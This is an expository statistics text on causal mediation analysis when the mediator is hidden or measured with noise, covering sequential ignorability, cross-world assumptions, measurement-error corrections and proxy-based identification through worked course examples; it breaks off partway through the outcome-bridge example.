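# Causal mediation analysis when the mediator cannot be directly measured

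## What does it mean for an intervention to work through a mediator?

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of an intervention into the part that passes through a particular intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. The intervention changes the mediator, which in turn changes the outcome. Psychologists, epidemiologists and political scientists use the method when they have reason to think an intervention works and want to know why. The social psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularized it in 1986 with a procedure based on linear regressions. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland began the formal study of effects that do not depend on any regression model, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl extended that work in 2001.

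A total effect can hide effects that work in opposite directions. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001, retells an old example about a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also promotes thrombosis, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy. Comparing women on and off the pill gives the sum of these two effects, which will vary between populations depending on how many of the women would otherwise become pregnant. Finding out what the pill itself does to the blood requires separating the two effects.

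Pregnancy is easy to observe, but many mediators are not. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates*, Yadav, Bo and colleagues (2026) ask whether depressive symptoms impair cognition through oxidative stress. The molecules involved are too short-lived to measure easily, so the researchers use DNA methylation readings instead. Abilities, beliefs and dispositions are no easier to measure, and researchers who name one as the reason an intervention works usually have only test scores or similar indirect evidence of it. Still, it helps to begin with a mediator that can be observed, because much of the difficulty arises even then.

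### Potential outcomes and the effects they define

Suppose a course is meant to raise some capacity. A person attends it (A = 1) or does not (A = 0), has the capacity afterwards (M = 1) or lacks it (M = 0), and later succeeds at a task (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0). Each person has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the result they would get after attending, and Y(0), the result they would get without the course. The difference between them is the effect of the course on that person. We can't observe this effect because we see only one of the two outcomes for each person. But if a coin toss decides who attends, the two groups differ beforehand only by chance, so the success rate in each group estimates the average of the corresponding potential outcome over everyone.

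The mediator also has potential values. M(1) is the capacity a person would have after the course, and M(0) is the capacity they would have without it. The outcome depends on both treatment and mediator, so Y(a, m) denotes the outcome if someone set the treatment to a and the mediator to m. Most of the difficulty in mediation analysis comes from Y(1, M(0)), the outcome for a person who attends the course but whose capacity stays at what it would have been if they had not attended.

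With E for the average over the population, the effects are:

- Total effect: E[Y(1) − Y(0)].
- Controlled direct effect at m: E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], the effect of treatment when the mediator has the same value m for everyone.
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))], the effect of switching treatment on while each person's mediator keeps its untreated value.
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))], the effect of moving each person's mediator from its untreated to its treated value while treatment stays on.

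The natural and controlled direct effects can differ, as an example from Pearl shows. A drug gives patients headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which may alter how well the drug works. Suppose one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only alongside aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the amount the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect is not zero when the patient gets a fixed dose of aspirin in both conditions, because the drug then works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer hoping to remove the headaches needs the natural one, because without the headaches patients would return to their own aspirin habits, which vary.

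There is no controlled indirect effect because, although holding the mediator fixed blocks the path through it, no variable can be held fixed to block the direct path. The claim that an intervention works through a mediator is therefore a claim about the natural indirect effect or some substitute for it.

The natural direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect because E[Y(1, M(0))] is added in one and subtracted in the other. This split is not unique. Pearl's indirect effect, E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))], holds treatment off while the mediator changes, and it pairs with a direct effect that holds the mediator at its treated value. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) compares the two splits, which agree when treatment and mediator do not interact on the additive scale and generally differ otherwise.

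### The course in numbers

Suppose a trial of the course produced these figures, and suppose for now that nothing else influences both capacity and success.

| | With the course | Without the course |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the capacity | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Success rate among people with the capacity | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Success rate among people without it | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the course, the success rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. Without it, the rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. The total effect is the difference, 0.25.

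To separate the indirect and direct effects, we need the success rate people would have if they attended but their capacity stayed as it would have been had they not attended, which is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. The indirect effect is then 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15 and the direct effect is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so three fifths of the benefit comes through the capacity. The rest might come from familiarity with the task or from encouragement.

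In this example the course adds 0.10 to the success rate whether or not a person has the capacity, so both controlled direct effects equal the natural direct effect, and the two ways of splitting the total effect give the same result. They agree because of the numbers we chose. If attenders with the capacity succeeded at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the total effect would be 0.39. The indirect effect would be 0.21 with treatment held on and 0.15 with treatment held off, and both values would be correct.

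### What the calculation assumes

There is reason to doubt the figure of 0.40, because nobody in the trial attended the course and kept the capacity they would have had without it. The calculation combined the success rates from one group with the distribution of capacity from the other.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that this is legitimate under an assumption they call sequential ignorability. Let C stand for covariates that researchers measured before treatment, and read ⊥ as "is independent of". For all values a, a′ and m:

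- {Y(a′, m), M(a)} ⊥ A, given C.
- Y(a′, m) ⊥ M(a), given A = a and C.

The first line means that, among people with the same covariates, those who got the treatment and those who did not do not differ in how their mediator or outcome would respond. The second line means that, among people with the same treatment and covariates, the mediator is as if randomly assigned. Each combination of treatment and mediator must also have a positive probability at every level of C, and the observed values must equal the potential values under the treatment the person received.

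Under these conditions the mediation formula gives the missing average:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = the sum, over all m and c, of E[Y | A = a, M = m, C = c] × P(M = m | A = a′, C = c) × P(C = c).

With a = 1, a′ = 0 and no covariates, the formula reduces to the sum that gave 0.40. Every term on the right describes observed data, so the assumption identifies the effect, meaning that with enough people, the data determine its value.

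Authors define sequential ignorability differently. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the name only for the absence of confounding for treatment and for mediator, and makes the comparison across treatment conditions a separate assumption. Here the name also covers that comparison, which enters through the second line because a and a′ may differ.

The covariates must come before treatment. Suppose the course also raises motivation, which affects both capacity and success. Y(1, M(0)) would then involve the same person's motivation in two states at once, raised for the outcome and unraised for the mediator, and the two states share causes. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show algebraically that the formula fails with such a confounder, even when researchers measure it. Extra assumptions, such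 as a fully linear model, can make the effects identifiable again.

### The product of coefficients

Baron and Kenny's method predates all of this, and researchers still use it widely. It fits one regression for the mediator and another for the outcome:

M = α₁ + βA + error

Y = α₂ + δA + γM + error

The indirect effect is the product βγ and the direct effect is δ. For the course, β is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and γ is 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.15, the same as before. The direct effect is 0.1.

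Imai and colleagues proved that the product βγ equals the indirect effect from the mediation formula when sequential ignorability holds, the linear equations are right, and the indirect effect is the same whether treatment is on or off. If treatment and mediator interact, one can add a term κAM to the outcome equation, and the indirect effect with treatment on becomes β(γ + κ). When treatment and mediator each take two values, the mediation formula multiplies the change in the mediator's frequency by the difference the mediator makes to the outcome among the treated. In logit and probit models, the product of coefficients no longer equals the indirect effect, so one has to average over predictions using the mediation formula.

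Baron and Kenny's 1986 method first required a significant total effect, but that requirement has since been dropped. Direct and indirect effects of opposite sign can cancel, as they might for the pill, so a total effect near zero is not evidence against mediation.

### Why randomising the course is not enough

Keele, Tingley and colleagues examine a real trial that resembles the course in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention*. The trial, JOBS II, randomly assigned 1,801 unemployed workers to workshops on job-search skills or a booklet of tips. Its designers expected the workshops to work by raising participants' confidence in their ability to look for a job, which they measured with a scale. Keele and colleagues estimated the total effect on employment at about six percentage points, with an interval that just included zero. They estimated that less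 than one point of that effect went through confidence.

Random assignment in JOBS II ensures that the first line of sequential ignorability holds, so we can estimate the workshops' effects on confidence and on employment. It does not ensure the second line, which concerns the link between confidence and employment, because nobody assigned confidence at random. Workers who left the workshops confident may have been healthier or better connected to begin with, and such people find jobs more easily anyway. Comparing confident with unconfident workers within the workshop group is therefore observational, even though the workshops were randomly assigned. To account for such differences, Keele and colleagues adjusted for age, education, income, economic hardship and several other covariates. This makes the second line more believable, but covariate data cannot confirm it.

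Randomising the mediator as well, in a second experiment, is not enough to identify the indirect effect. Keele and colleagues construct a population in which the treatment raises the mediator by 0.2 on average and the mediator raises the outcome by 0.2 on average, yet the indirect effect is −0.2. This happens because the people whose mediator responds to treatment are the people whom the mediator harms.

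The same thing can happen in the course example without changing any figure in its table. Suppose that 40% of people would have the capacity with or without the course, 30% would gain it from the course, and 30% would lack it either way. Only the gainers contribute to the indirect effect, because the course changes only their capacity. Suppose also that the capacity raises the gainers' success rate less than it would raise the others'. Among attenders, the success rate with the capacity would be 1.0 for the 40% who would always have it, 0.3 for the gainers and 0.7 for those who would never have it. Without the capacity, the rate would be 0.2 in every group. The rates without the course stay the same. Attenders with the capacity then succeed at a rate of (0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.7, as in the table. If an experimenter could give the capacity to every attender, their success rate would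 also be 0.7. But the indirect effect is now 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.03, and the direct effect is 0.22.

So two populations can match on every average that an experiment on separate groups could produce, even though 60% of the benefit works through the capacity in one and 12% in the other.

### The comparison across worlds

The second population violated the cross-world part of the assumption, which requires Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0). How a person would perform after the course depended on the capacity the same person would have had without it. A trial that puts each person in only one condition cannot detect this dependence, because it never yields both values for the same person.

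Robins and Greenland described an experiment that could check this, in which researchers would observe a person under treatment, return everything to its state before treatment, and then observe the same person without treatment. This may be roughly possible with some drugs whose effects are short-lived. It is impossible even in principle for training, and for most interventions that change beliefs or abilities, because a person cannot unlearn a course.

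The assumption can fail even where there is no ordinary confounding. Andrews and Didelez show this with a hypothetical case about knee replacement, walking speed and quality of life. Suppose a gene damages knee joints and slows walking, but only in people who keep their natural knees, and also causes bad scarring after surgery, which lowers quality of life. Among people without surgery, the gene affects quality of life only through walking speed, while among people with surgery it affects quality of life but not walking speed. The comparison of slow with normal walkers is therefore unconfounded within either group. But the gene links the walking speed a person would have without surgery to the quality of life they would have with it, so the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

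The size of the error is hard to state in general. Andrews and Didelez tried a large grid of settings they considered plausible for the knee example. With a yes-or-no outcome, the error never exceeded 0.04, but in one setting it turned a direct effect of −0.055 into an estimate of −0.017. With a continuous outcome, the error reached about three residual standard deviations. The largest errors came from strong interactions between the treatment, the mediator and the hidden gene.

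Statisticians disagree about how concerning the assumption of cross-world independence is. In Pearl's models, each variable is a function of its causes and its own independent noise, which implies cross-world independence. Robins uses a weaker model that restricts only what happens under one treatment at a time, so the assumption has to be added separately. Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary trial which model is correct.

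Without the cross-world assumption, one can still give a range for each effect. For the course, the bounds that Andrews and Didelez describe put the direct effect between −0.20 and 0.30, and therefore the indirect effect between −0.05 and 0.45. The ranges are this wide even when capacity is observed perfectly and there is no ordinary confounding, so the single answer of 0.15 depends almost entirely on the cross-world assumption.

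Another option is to keep the number but interpret it differently. Instead of giving each attender the capacity they would have had without the course, we can imagine assigning the capacity at random, first to 40% of attenders and then to 70%. The success rate rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in both of the populations above, and no cross-world assumption is needed. Nabi and Benkeser review this "interventional" effect along with others that avoid cross-world quantities, and they acknowledge that it describes the result of shifting the mediator's distribution and need not describe how the treatment works. In the second population, the mechanism accounts for only 0.03, but the interventional effect is still 0.15. The effect is therefore a poor substitute for someone who wants to know whether a course works through a capacity, though it may suit a planner who wants to know what raising the capacity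 would achieve. Some experimental designs also avoid the problem, each with assumptions of its own.

### One noisy measurement, several, or none

The total effect is the same even if the capacity can't be measured, because it is the difference between 0.55 and 0.30, and neither figure involves M. *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about studies without randomisation: as long as the covariates deal with confounding of the treatment, estimating the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) does not require measuring the mediator. A trial can therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that a course works without any measurement of the capacity credited with the effect.

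An unmeasured M is a problem for splitting the effect into direct and indirect parts, because the mediation formula requires the distribution of the capacity, M, in the untreated group and the success rate at each level of M in the treated group. Researchers' options depend on what they have in place of M.

Researchers may have one noisy measurement, M*, of the mediator M, such as a score on a single test. They can then estimate how scores vary with the course and how success varies with scores. But a fairly accurate test of a capacity that matters moderately can produce the same figures as a poor test of a capacity that matters a great deal. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information about the test's errors. Using M* as though it were M generally biases the split between direct and indirect effects.

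Having several measurements improves the prospects for identification, because two imperfect measurements of the same hidden variable carry information about each other's errors. The measurements may be two proxies, W and Z, with different relations to the treatment and the outcome, or a set of indicators X1 to Xk that a factor model ties to a common source. Ghassami and colleagues prove that two suitable proxies can identify the natural effects even when M is unobserved. Yadav and colleagues write that with a fixed number of measurements, the effects are generally not identified without strong restrictions on how the data arose. In their own linear factor model, the effects become identified only as the number of measurements grows. The two results are compatible because suitable proxies must themselves satisfy strong restrictions on which variables may influence which, and on how much the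 proxies vary with the mediator. Both results also assume sequential ignorability for the hidden mediator, so good measurement would not remove any of the difficulties with confounding or with the cross-world comparison.

Finally, we may have no measurement of the mediator at all, not even an indirect one, and only have data on the treatment and outcome. For the course, we would then know only that the success rate is 0.55 with it and 0.30 without it, which is compatible with almost any account of how it works. Even if we grant sequential ignorability, the missing average E[Y(1, M(0))] could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the direct effect could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.70 and the indirect effect anywhere from −0.45 to 0.55. An analyst can still get a single estimate by assuming full mediation, meaning that the course affects success only through the capacity. The indirect effect then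 equals the total effect, 0.25. Keele and colleagues point out that in JOBS II the same assumption would mean that a job-training programme cannot help anyone find work except by making them more confident.

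## What goes wrong when a noisy measurement stands in for the mediator?

Most researchers who name a capacity as the mediator analyse their measurement of it as if it were the capacity itself. *Errors-in-Variables Regression as a Viable Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Hayes, Allison and Alexander) reviewed 84 articles from *Psychological Science*, published between 2020 and 2025, that contained a mediation analysis. Every article reported how reliable its scales were, so the researchers knew that their scores contained random error, but only two articles used a model that could allow for it.

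Random error in measuring the mediator biases the estimated split between direct and indirect effects, even in a large sample, though it leaves the estimate of the total effect unbiased.

### How noise moves an effect from one path to the other

Take the two regressions of the product method, M = α₁ + βA + u and Y = α₂ + δA + γM + e, and suppose that sequential ignorability holds. (Psychologists usually write a, b and c′ for β, γ and δ.) Researchers do not see M. They see M* = M + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and is unrelated to the treatment, the true mediator and the outcome. The reliability r is the share of the variance of M* within a treatment arm that comes from M:

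r = Var(M | A) / [Var(M | A) + Var(ε)]

Now run both regressions with M* in place of M.

- The effect of treatment on the mediator is still β. The noise averages zero in both arms, so mean scores differ between arms by as much as mean capacities do.
- The effect of the mediator on the outcome shrinks from γ to rγ. Within an arm, this slope is the covariance of Y and M* divided by the variance of M*. Noise leaves the covariance at γVar(M | A) but increases the variance.
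- The total effect is still δ + βγ, because it does not involve the mediator.

The apparent indirect effect is therefore rβγ. The direct effect absorbs the remainder and becomes δ + (1 − r)βγ.

Suppose β = 0.5, γ = 0.8 and δ = 0, so that the whole effect of 0.40 goes through the mediator. With a reliability of 0.6, the analysis gives an indirect effect of 0.24 and a direct effect of 0.16, so only 60% of the effect appears to be mediated.

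The spurious 0.16 arises because the regression compares people in different arms who have the same score but, on average, different capacities. Scores include random error, so the best estimate of someone's capacity lies between their score and their arm's average. The treated arm's average is 0.5 higher, so at equal scores treated people have 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 more capacity on average, which raises their outcome by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

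A larger sample does not remove the bias caused by measurement error. Hayes and colleagues simulated 5,000 studies at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 1,000 people, and ordinary regression was as biased in the large studies as in the small ones. In some of the simulated populations, its confidence intervals missed the true indirect effect more often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

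Measurement error in the mediator can exaggerate the direct effect, but it can also make a real direct effect disappear or change sign, as Hayes and Lunney (2025) point out in *Consequences of and Remedies for Unaccounted-for Random Measurement Error in Mediation Analysis*. If the treatment in the example also did direct harm, with δ = −0.16, the analysis would show no direct effect. With δ = −0.10, it would show a benefit of 0.06.

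Researchers often take an association that remains after adjusting for a mediator as evidence of another pathway. In *Quantification of Bias in Direct Effects Estimates*, Le Cessie, Debeij and colleagues (2012) examined a case where blood group predicts venous thrombosis and a clotting protein, factor VIII, may explain why. They concluded that error in measuring factor VIII could have badly distorted the estimated direct effect of blood group. Their formulas are meant to help researchers rule out this kind of bias before concluding that a direct effect exists.

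The r in these formulas is the reliability within a treatment arm, which is usually lower than the whole-population reliability in a test's manual. If the overall reliability is ρ and the correlation between treatment and score is q, Hayes and Lunney's formulas imply that r = (ρ − q²) / (1 − q²). For example, when ρ is 0.7 and q is 0.5, the reliability within each arm is only 0.6. The more a course raises the capacity, the more of the scale's true variance lies between the arms, where it does not help estimate γ.

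### A test that people pass or fail

In the course example, people either have the capacity or lack it. Suppose 80% of people with the capacity pass a test W, and 30% of people without it do. If researchers treat W as the mediator, they get the results in the right-hand column below.

| | Using the true capacity | Using the test |
|---|---|---|
| Share who have it or pass, with the course | 0.70 | 0.65 |
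| Share who have it or pass, without the course | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Success rate of attenders who have it or pass | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Success rate of attenders who lack it or fail | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Indirect effect | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.215 |

The test classifies about three quarters of people correctly, yet the analysis loses more than three quarters of the indirect effect. Misclassification halves the estimated difference the course makes to the mediator, from 0.30 to 0.15, and also cuts the estimated difference the mediator makes to success, from 0.50 to 0.23. Valeri (2012) notes in *Statistical Methods for Causal Mediation Analysis* that noise in a continuous mediator does not shrink the first difference.

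With a binary mediator and no covariates, the apparent indirect effect equals the true one multiplied by the test's reliability among the treated. Here the reliability is 0.23 and the true indirect effect is 0.15, so the apparent effect is 0.23 × 0.15 = 0.035. Since reliability lies between 0 and 1, measurement error can shrink the apparent indirect effect but cannot enlarge it or change its sign, even if treatment and mediator interact. Valeri credits Ogburn and VanderWeele with establishing the direction of this bias in 2012. In the same year, VanderWeele, Valeri and Ogburn showed that the biased direct and indirect effects still add up to the correct total effect, provided the analysis does not impose a wrong regression model.

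Social epidemiologists often report the percentage of an effect that a mediator explains. In the simulations in *Misclassification of the mediator matters when estimating indirect effects*, this percentage fell quickly as misclassification of the mediator became more common, but misclassification of the exposure hardly affected it.

### When the direction of the bias is hard to predict

The proviso about regression models matters in practice. Valeri simulated a continuous mediator with a reliability of about two thirds. Without an interaction between treatment and mediator, the estimated indirect effect was 33% too low and the estimated direct effect 33% too high, as the formulas predict. With an interaction, the estimates were too high by 5% for the indirect effect, 60% for the direct effect and 23% for the total effect.

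This happens because Valeri's regression included an interaction between treatment and the score but none between treatment and the covariates. The best guess at a person's capacity depends on their covariates as well as their score, so if capacity matters more under treatment, the covariates also matter more under treatment in a regression on scores. When treatment takes only two values, adding the missing interactions restores the simple shrinkage by r.

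When a model has several mediators, one may appear more important than another partly because it was measured more reliably. Hayes and colleagues reanalysed data from 617 social media users on whether people who edit their photos find themselves less attractive. The proposed mediators were viewing oneself through the eyes of others, measured with a reliability of 0.89, and comparing one's appearance with other people's, measured with a reliability of 0.73. In ordinary regression, the indirect effect through the first mediator was 2.7 times as large as the effect through the second, and the difference was statistically significant. After correction for measurement error, the ratio fell to about 1.8 and the difference was no longer significant. Cole and Preacher (2014) warn that such problems become more serious and harder to solve as models grow more complex.

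Measurement error can make a variable look like a mediator when it isn't one. Suppose the course leads to success by some other route, and success then builds the capacity. With perfect measurements, treatment and capacity would be unrelated among people with the same outcome, which would show that the capacity comes last. If the outcome is measured with error, some association remains, and the data look like partial mediation through the capacity. *The trouble with triples*, which deals mainly with genetic studies, makes the general point that, with measurement error, data from any causal structure on three variables are consistent with partial mediation. Larger samples make a false finding of partial mediation more likely. Measuring the capacity before the outcome occurs rules out the possibility that success built the measured capacity, but it does not make the measurement more accurate.

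### A course that teaches the test

Unlike the errors discussed so far, which depend only on the true mediator, differential error also depends on the treatment or the outcome. A training course can cause it if participants practise exercises that resemble the test, or learn how to pace themselves, and score higher without gaining more of the capacity the test is meant to measure.

In the linear model, suppose that attending adds κ to everyone's score on top of any real gain. The apparent effect of treatment on the mediator is then β + κ, and the apparent indirect effect is r(β + κ)γ. Suppose also that the course does not change the capacity, so β = 0, but adds κ = 0.5 to scores and improves the outcome by 0.24 through encouragement. With γ = 0.8 and r = 0.6 as before, the apparent indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the apparent direct effect is zero. The whole benefit therefore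 appears to come through a capacity that the course never changed. A perfectly reliable test would make this error worse, raising the apparent indirect effect to 0.40.

Teaching the test can also lower the apparent indirect effect. Suppose the course in the table above adds some drilling, so that 60% of attenders without the capacity pass instead of 30%. The gap in pass rates between the arms widens from 0.15 to 0.24. But a pass is now weaker evidence of the capacity, so the difference in success between those who pass and those who fail drops from 0.23 to 0.11. The apparent indirect effect falls from 0.035 to 0.026.

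Measurement errors that depend on the outcome are just as much of a problem. People who are asked about their earlier confidence after finding work may remember having been more confident than they were. Medical records raise a similar problem, and *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, describes how Jackson and colleagues handled it in a study of antipsychotic drugs and death. The mediators were medical events during follow-up, which the records could miss. Jackson and colleagues assumed that the records caught between 25% and 75% of real events, and let this percentage differ between patients who died and patients who survived. For some events, the corrected proportion mediated was higher than the uncorrected estimate, and it rose further as the assumed percentage fell. The percentage assumed for survivors appeared to affect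 the results more than the percentage assumed for patients who died.

If the mediator is binary, an analyst can correct for error that depends on the outcome by assuming separate error rates for each outcome. *Identification Mathematics*, the documentation for the software package Medrobust, gives the equations. The analyst can then use plausible ranges for the error rates to calculate a range for each effect. The equations have no unique solution if, for either outcome, people with the capacity are exactly as likely to pass as people without it.

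### Two errors that cancel

Confounding often biases the estimate in the opposite direction from measurement noise. In the job-search trial, unmeasured differences such as better connections could make the effect of confidence look larger than it is, while noise in the confidence scale would make it look smaller.

Suppose that unmeasured causes of this kind would raise the estimated slope from γ to γ + k if the mediator were measured perfectly. With a noisy measurement, the slope is r(γ + k). In the linear example, where γ = 0.8 and r = 0.6, a k of 0.53 brings the slope back to 0.8. The estimated indirect effect is then 0.40, which is correct, even though the estimate wrongly assumes that there are no such causes and no measurement error.

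Reducing only the measurement error would now make the estimate worse. A better scale, with a reliability of 0.9, would give an indirect effect of 0.60, and a full correction for measurement error would give 0.67. Both exceed the total effect of 0.40, so the direct effect would appear harmful. With weaker confounding, correcting only for measurement error would still help. If k were 0.1, the correction would move the slope from 0.54 to 0.90, which is closer to 0.8. But an analyst who has not dealt with confounding does not know how large k is, and so cannot tell whether the correction would help.

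### Correcting for a known reliability

If r is known and the linear model is right, dividing the slope on M* by r corrects the error. In the original example, the slope is 0.48, and 0.48 / 0.6 gives back 0.8. The indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and subtracting it from the total effect leaves a direct effect of zero.

Errors-in-variables regression, which Hayes and colleagues recommend, does the same thing for models with several noisy predictors. Ordinary regression relies on the variances and covariances of the variables. Random error inflates the variances but not the covariances, so this method subtracts the error's share from each predictor's variance and then runs the regression as usual. In the simulations this removed almost all of the bias, and about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The correction makes little difference when the scale is reliable.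 In one randomised study of 171 people, nature photographs raised participants' sense of authenticity, apparently by improving their mood. The mood scale had a reliability of 0.91, and the correction changed the estimates only modestly.

Interactions make the choice of method more important. Valeri compared three:

- The method of moments solves the bias formulas for the true coefficients.
- Regression calibration replaces each score with a prediction of the true mediator from the score, treatment and covariates.
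- SIMEX, short for simulation-extrapolation, adds further noise to the scores on purpose, tracks how the estimates deteriorate, and extrapolates back to no noise.

In the simulation with an interaction, the method of moments overstated the indirect effect by 46%, compared with 5% with no correction. Regression calibration was within 1% of the true effect. Corrected estimates also vary more from sample to sample, though in Valeri's simulations without an interaction, the reduction in bias far outweighed the added variability.

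Correcting for errors in a binary test requires its pass rates among people with and without the capacity. In the course example, these are 80% and 30%. Since 65% of attenders pass, the share of attenders with the capacity must be (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70. Applying the same calculation to attenders who succeed recovers the success rates of attenders with and without the capacity, and therefore the indirect effect of 0.15.

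The correction depends on where the analyst gets the reliability, r. If the true r is 0.6 and the analyst assumes 0.8, the corrected indirect effect is 0.30 instead of 0.40. Assuming 0.5 gives 0.48, which is more than the total effect. An analyst who is unsure of r can try a range of values or look for a second proxy.

A more serious problem arises when the mediator is a claimed capacity, because the scale may measure something other than that capacity. Researchers usually estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the items on a scale agree more with one another. But items can agree because they all reward familiarity with the format or a willingness to give flattering answers, and alpha counts this agreement as true variance. The correction then recovers the effect through whatever the items share. Hayes and colleagues state that their method addresses random error, not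 whether a scale measures what the researcher claims.

### Constructed instruments

Some methods don't need an outside estimate of the measurement's reliability. They use an instrument, which here means a variable that predicts the true value of the noisy variable, is unrelated to its error, and does not appear separately in the outcome equation. Such variables are hard to find, but an analyst can sometimes build one from the data already collected.

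In *Measurement Error-Robust Causal Inference via Constructed Instrumental Variables*, Miles, Valeri and Coull (2024) construct instruments for noisy exposures and confounders. Suppose that the outcome depends linearly on a confounder and the treatment dose, while the average confounder rises with the dose along a curve. The square of the dose then helps to predict the hidden confounder and does not otherwise enter the outcome equation, so it can serve as the instrument. They applied this method to data on mothers in Bangladesh to study whether protein intake, measured noisily with food journals, affects a baby's length at birth through exposure to lead.

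Their method does not cover noise in the mediator. In a randomised trial, it could still help with a confounder such as earlier ability, which researchers may have measured only with an unreliable pre-test.

In *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding*, Fulcher, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018) use the difference in the mediator's variance between the two arms to estimate its effect on the outcome. Suppose the true capacity has a variance of 1.5 without the course and 2.5 with it, and the noise has a variance of 1 in both arms. The scores then have variances of 2.5 and 3.5. If the slope of the outcome on true capacity is γ = 0.8, the covariances of score and outcome are 1.2 and 2.0. Dividing the difference in covariances by the difference in variances gives 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8, the correct slope. The noise cancels because its variance is the same in both arms.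 Confounding of the capacity and the outcome also cancels if it adds the same amount to both covariances.

This result is appealing because it deals with noise and confounding together. But the course has to change how widely the capacity varies as well as its average, and if the change is small the estimate will be unstable. The capacity must also have the same effect on the outcome in both arms. If the course teaches the test, its apparent effect on the capacity will be too large, even if it adds the same amount to every attender's score and so leaves the slope correct. *Robust Estimation of Pure/Natural Direct Effects with Mediator Measurement Error* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Lin, 2012) gives a method for estimating the direct effect that needs no validation data or repeated measurements and tolerates one specific form of additive differential error.

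## When can proxies of a hidden mediator recover its indirect effect?

Ghassami and colleagues proved that, with two suitable proxies of the mediator, the data determine the natural effects even if nobody knows how accurate either proxy is. An analyst who instead corrects for a noisy test needs its reliability or error rates from outside the study.

In the course example, let W be the test from the previous section, with a pass rate of 80% among people with the capacity and 30% among people without it. Let Z be the instructor's good-or-poor rating of each attendee at the end of the course. The analyst sees the test results and ratings but does not know those pass rates or how often the instructor is right.

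### What the proxies must satisfy

The theorem needs two independence conditions:

- Y ⊥ Z, given A, M and C. Among people with the same treatment, capacity and covariates, the rating carries no further information about success.
- W ⊥ {A, Z}, given M and C. Among people with the same capacity and covariates, neither attendance nor the rating carries any further information about the test result.

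Two measurements with purely random, unrelated errors meet both conditions, but the conditions also allow some direct effects. The course may affect Z directly, as it would if the instructor rated everyone generously, and W may affect the outcome directly, as it would if employers saw the test results. However, the course must not affect W except through the capacity, and Z must not predict success except through the capacity. A researcher with two tests therefore has to decide which one to use as W.

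As before, the analyst must also assume sequential ignorability for the capacity itself.

### Completeness

Z must also carry enough information about the mediator, a condition statisticians call completeness. Suppose two functions each assign a number to every level of the mediator. If their averages are equal at every value of Z among treated people with the same covariates, the two functions must be identical.

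When the capacity and the rating are both yes-or-no variables, this only requires that the capacity be more or less common among attenders with good ratings than among those with poor ratings. When the mediator has more levels, Z needs at least as many categories as the mediator. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser, 2025) expresses this as a requirement that the distributions of Z at the different levels of the hidden variable be linearly independent.

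The method can fail when the rating has fewer levels than the capacity. Suppose the rating still has two levels but the capacity has three. Among attenders with good ratings, 20% have low capacity, 30% middling and 50% high. Among those with poor ratings, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. If attenders at the three levels succeed at rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the success rate is 0.57 for good ratings and 0.42 for poor ones. Rates of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.85 would give the same two averages. But if 40% of non-attenders have low capacity, 40% middling and 20% high, the missing average E[Y(1, M(0))] is 0.46 in the first case and 0.41 in the second. The only outcome data the method uses are the averages at each rating, so it gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

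Most abilities come in degrees, so a pass-or-fail test is usually too coarse to serve as Z, although an analyst may still be able to bound the effect. Researchers cannot verify completeness from data, because it involves the hidden mediator. Guo and colleagues note that if Z has more dimensions than the hidden variable, any distribution that violates completeness lies arbitrarily close to one that satisfies it. This suggests that exact failure is rare, but a near-failure still makes the estimates very unstable. *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels* (2021) describes a companion condition on how Z varies with W, which researchers can check because it involves only observed variables.

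### The outcome bridge

The method looks for a function h of the proxy W that can stand in for the outcome. Using treated people only, the analyst chooses h so that its average matches the average outcome at every value of Z:

E[Y | Z, A = 1, C] = E[h(W, C) | Z, A = 1, C]

Ghassami and colleagues call h the outcome bridge function, and assume that a solution exists. The analyst then applies h to the test results of untreated people:

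E[Y(1, M(0))] = the sum, over all c, of E[h(W, c) | A = 0, C = c] × P(C = c).

In the course example, suppose that 90% of attenders with a good rating have the capacity, compared with 30% of those with a poor rating. The analyst sees only the figures that result from these percentages.

| Among attenders | Good rating (Z = 1) | Poor rating (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.65 | 0.35 |
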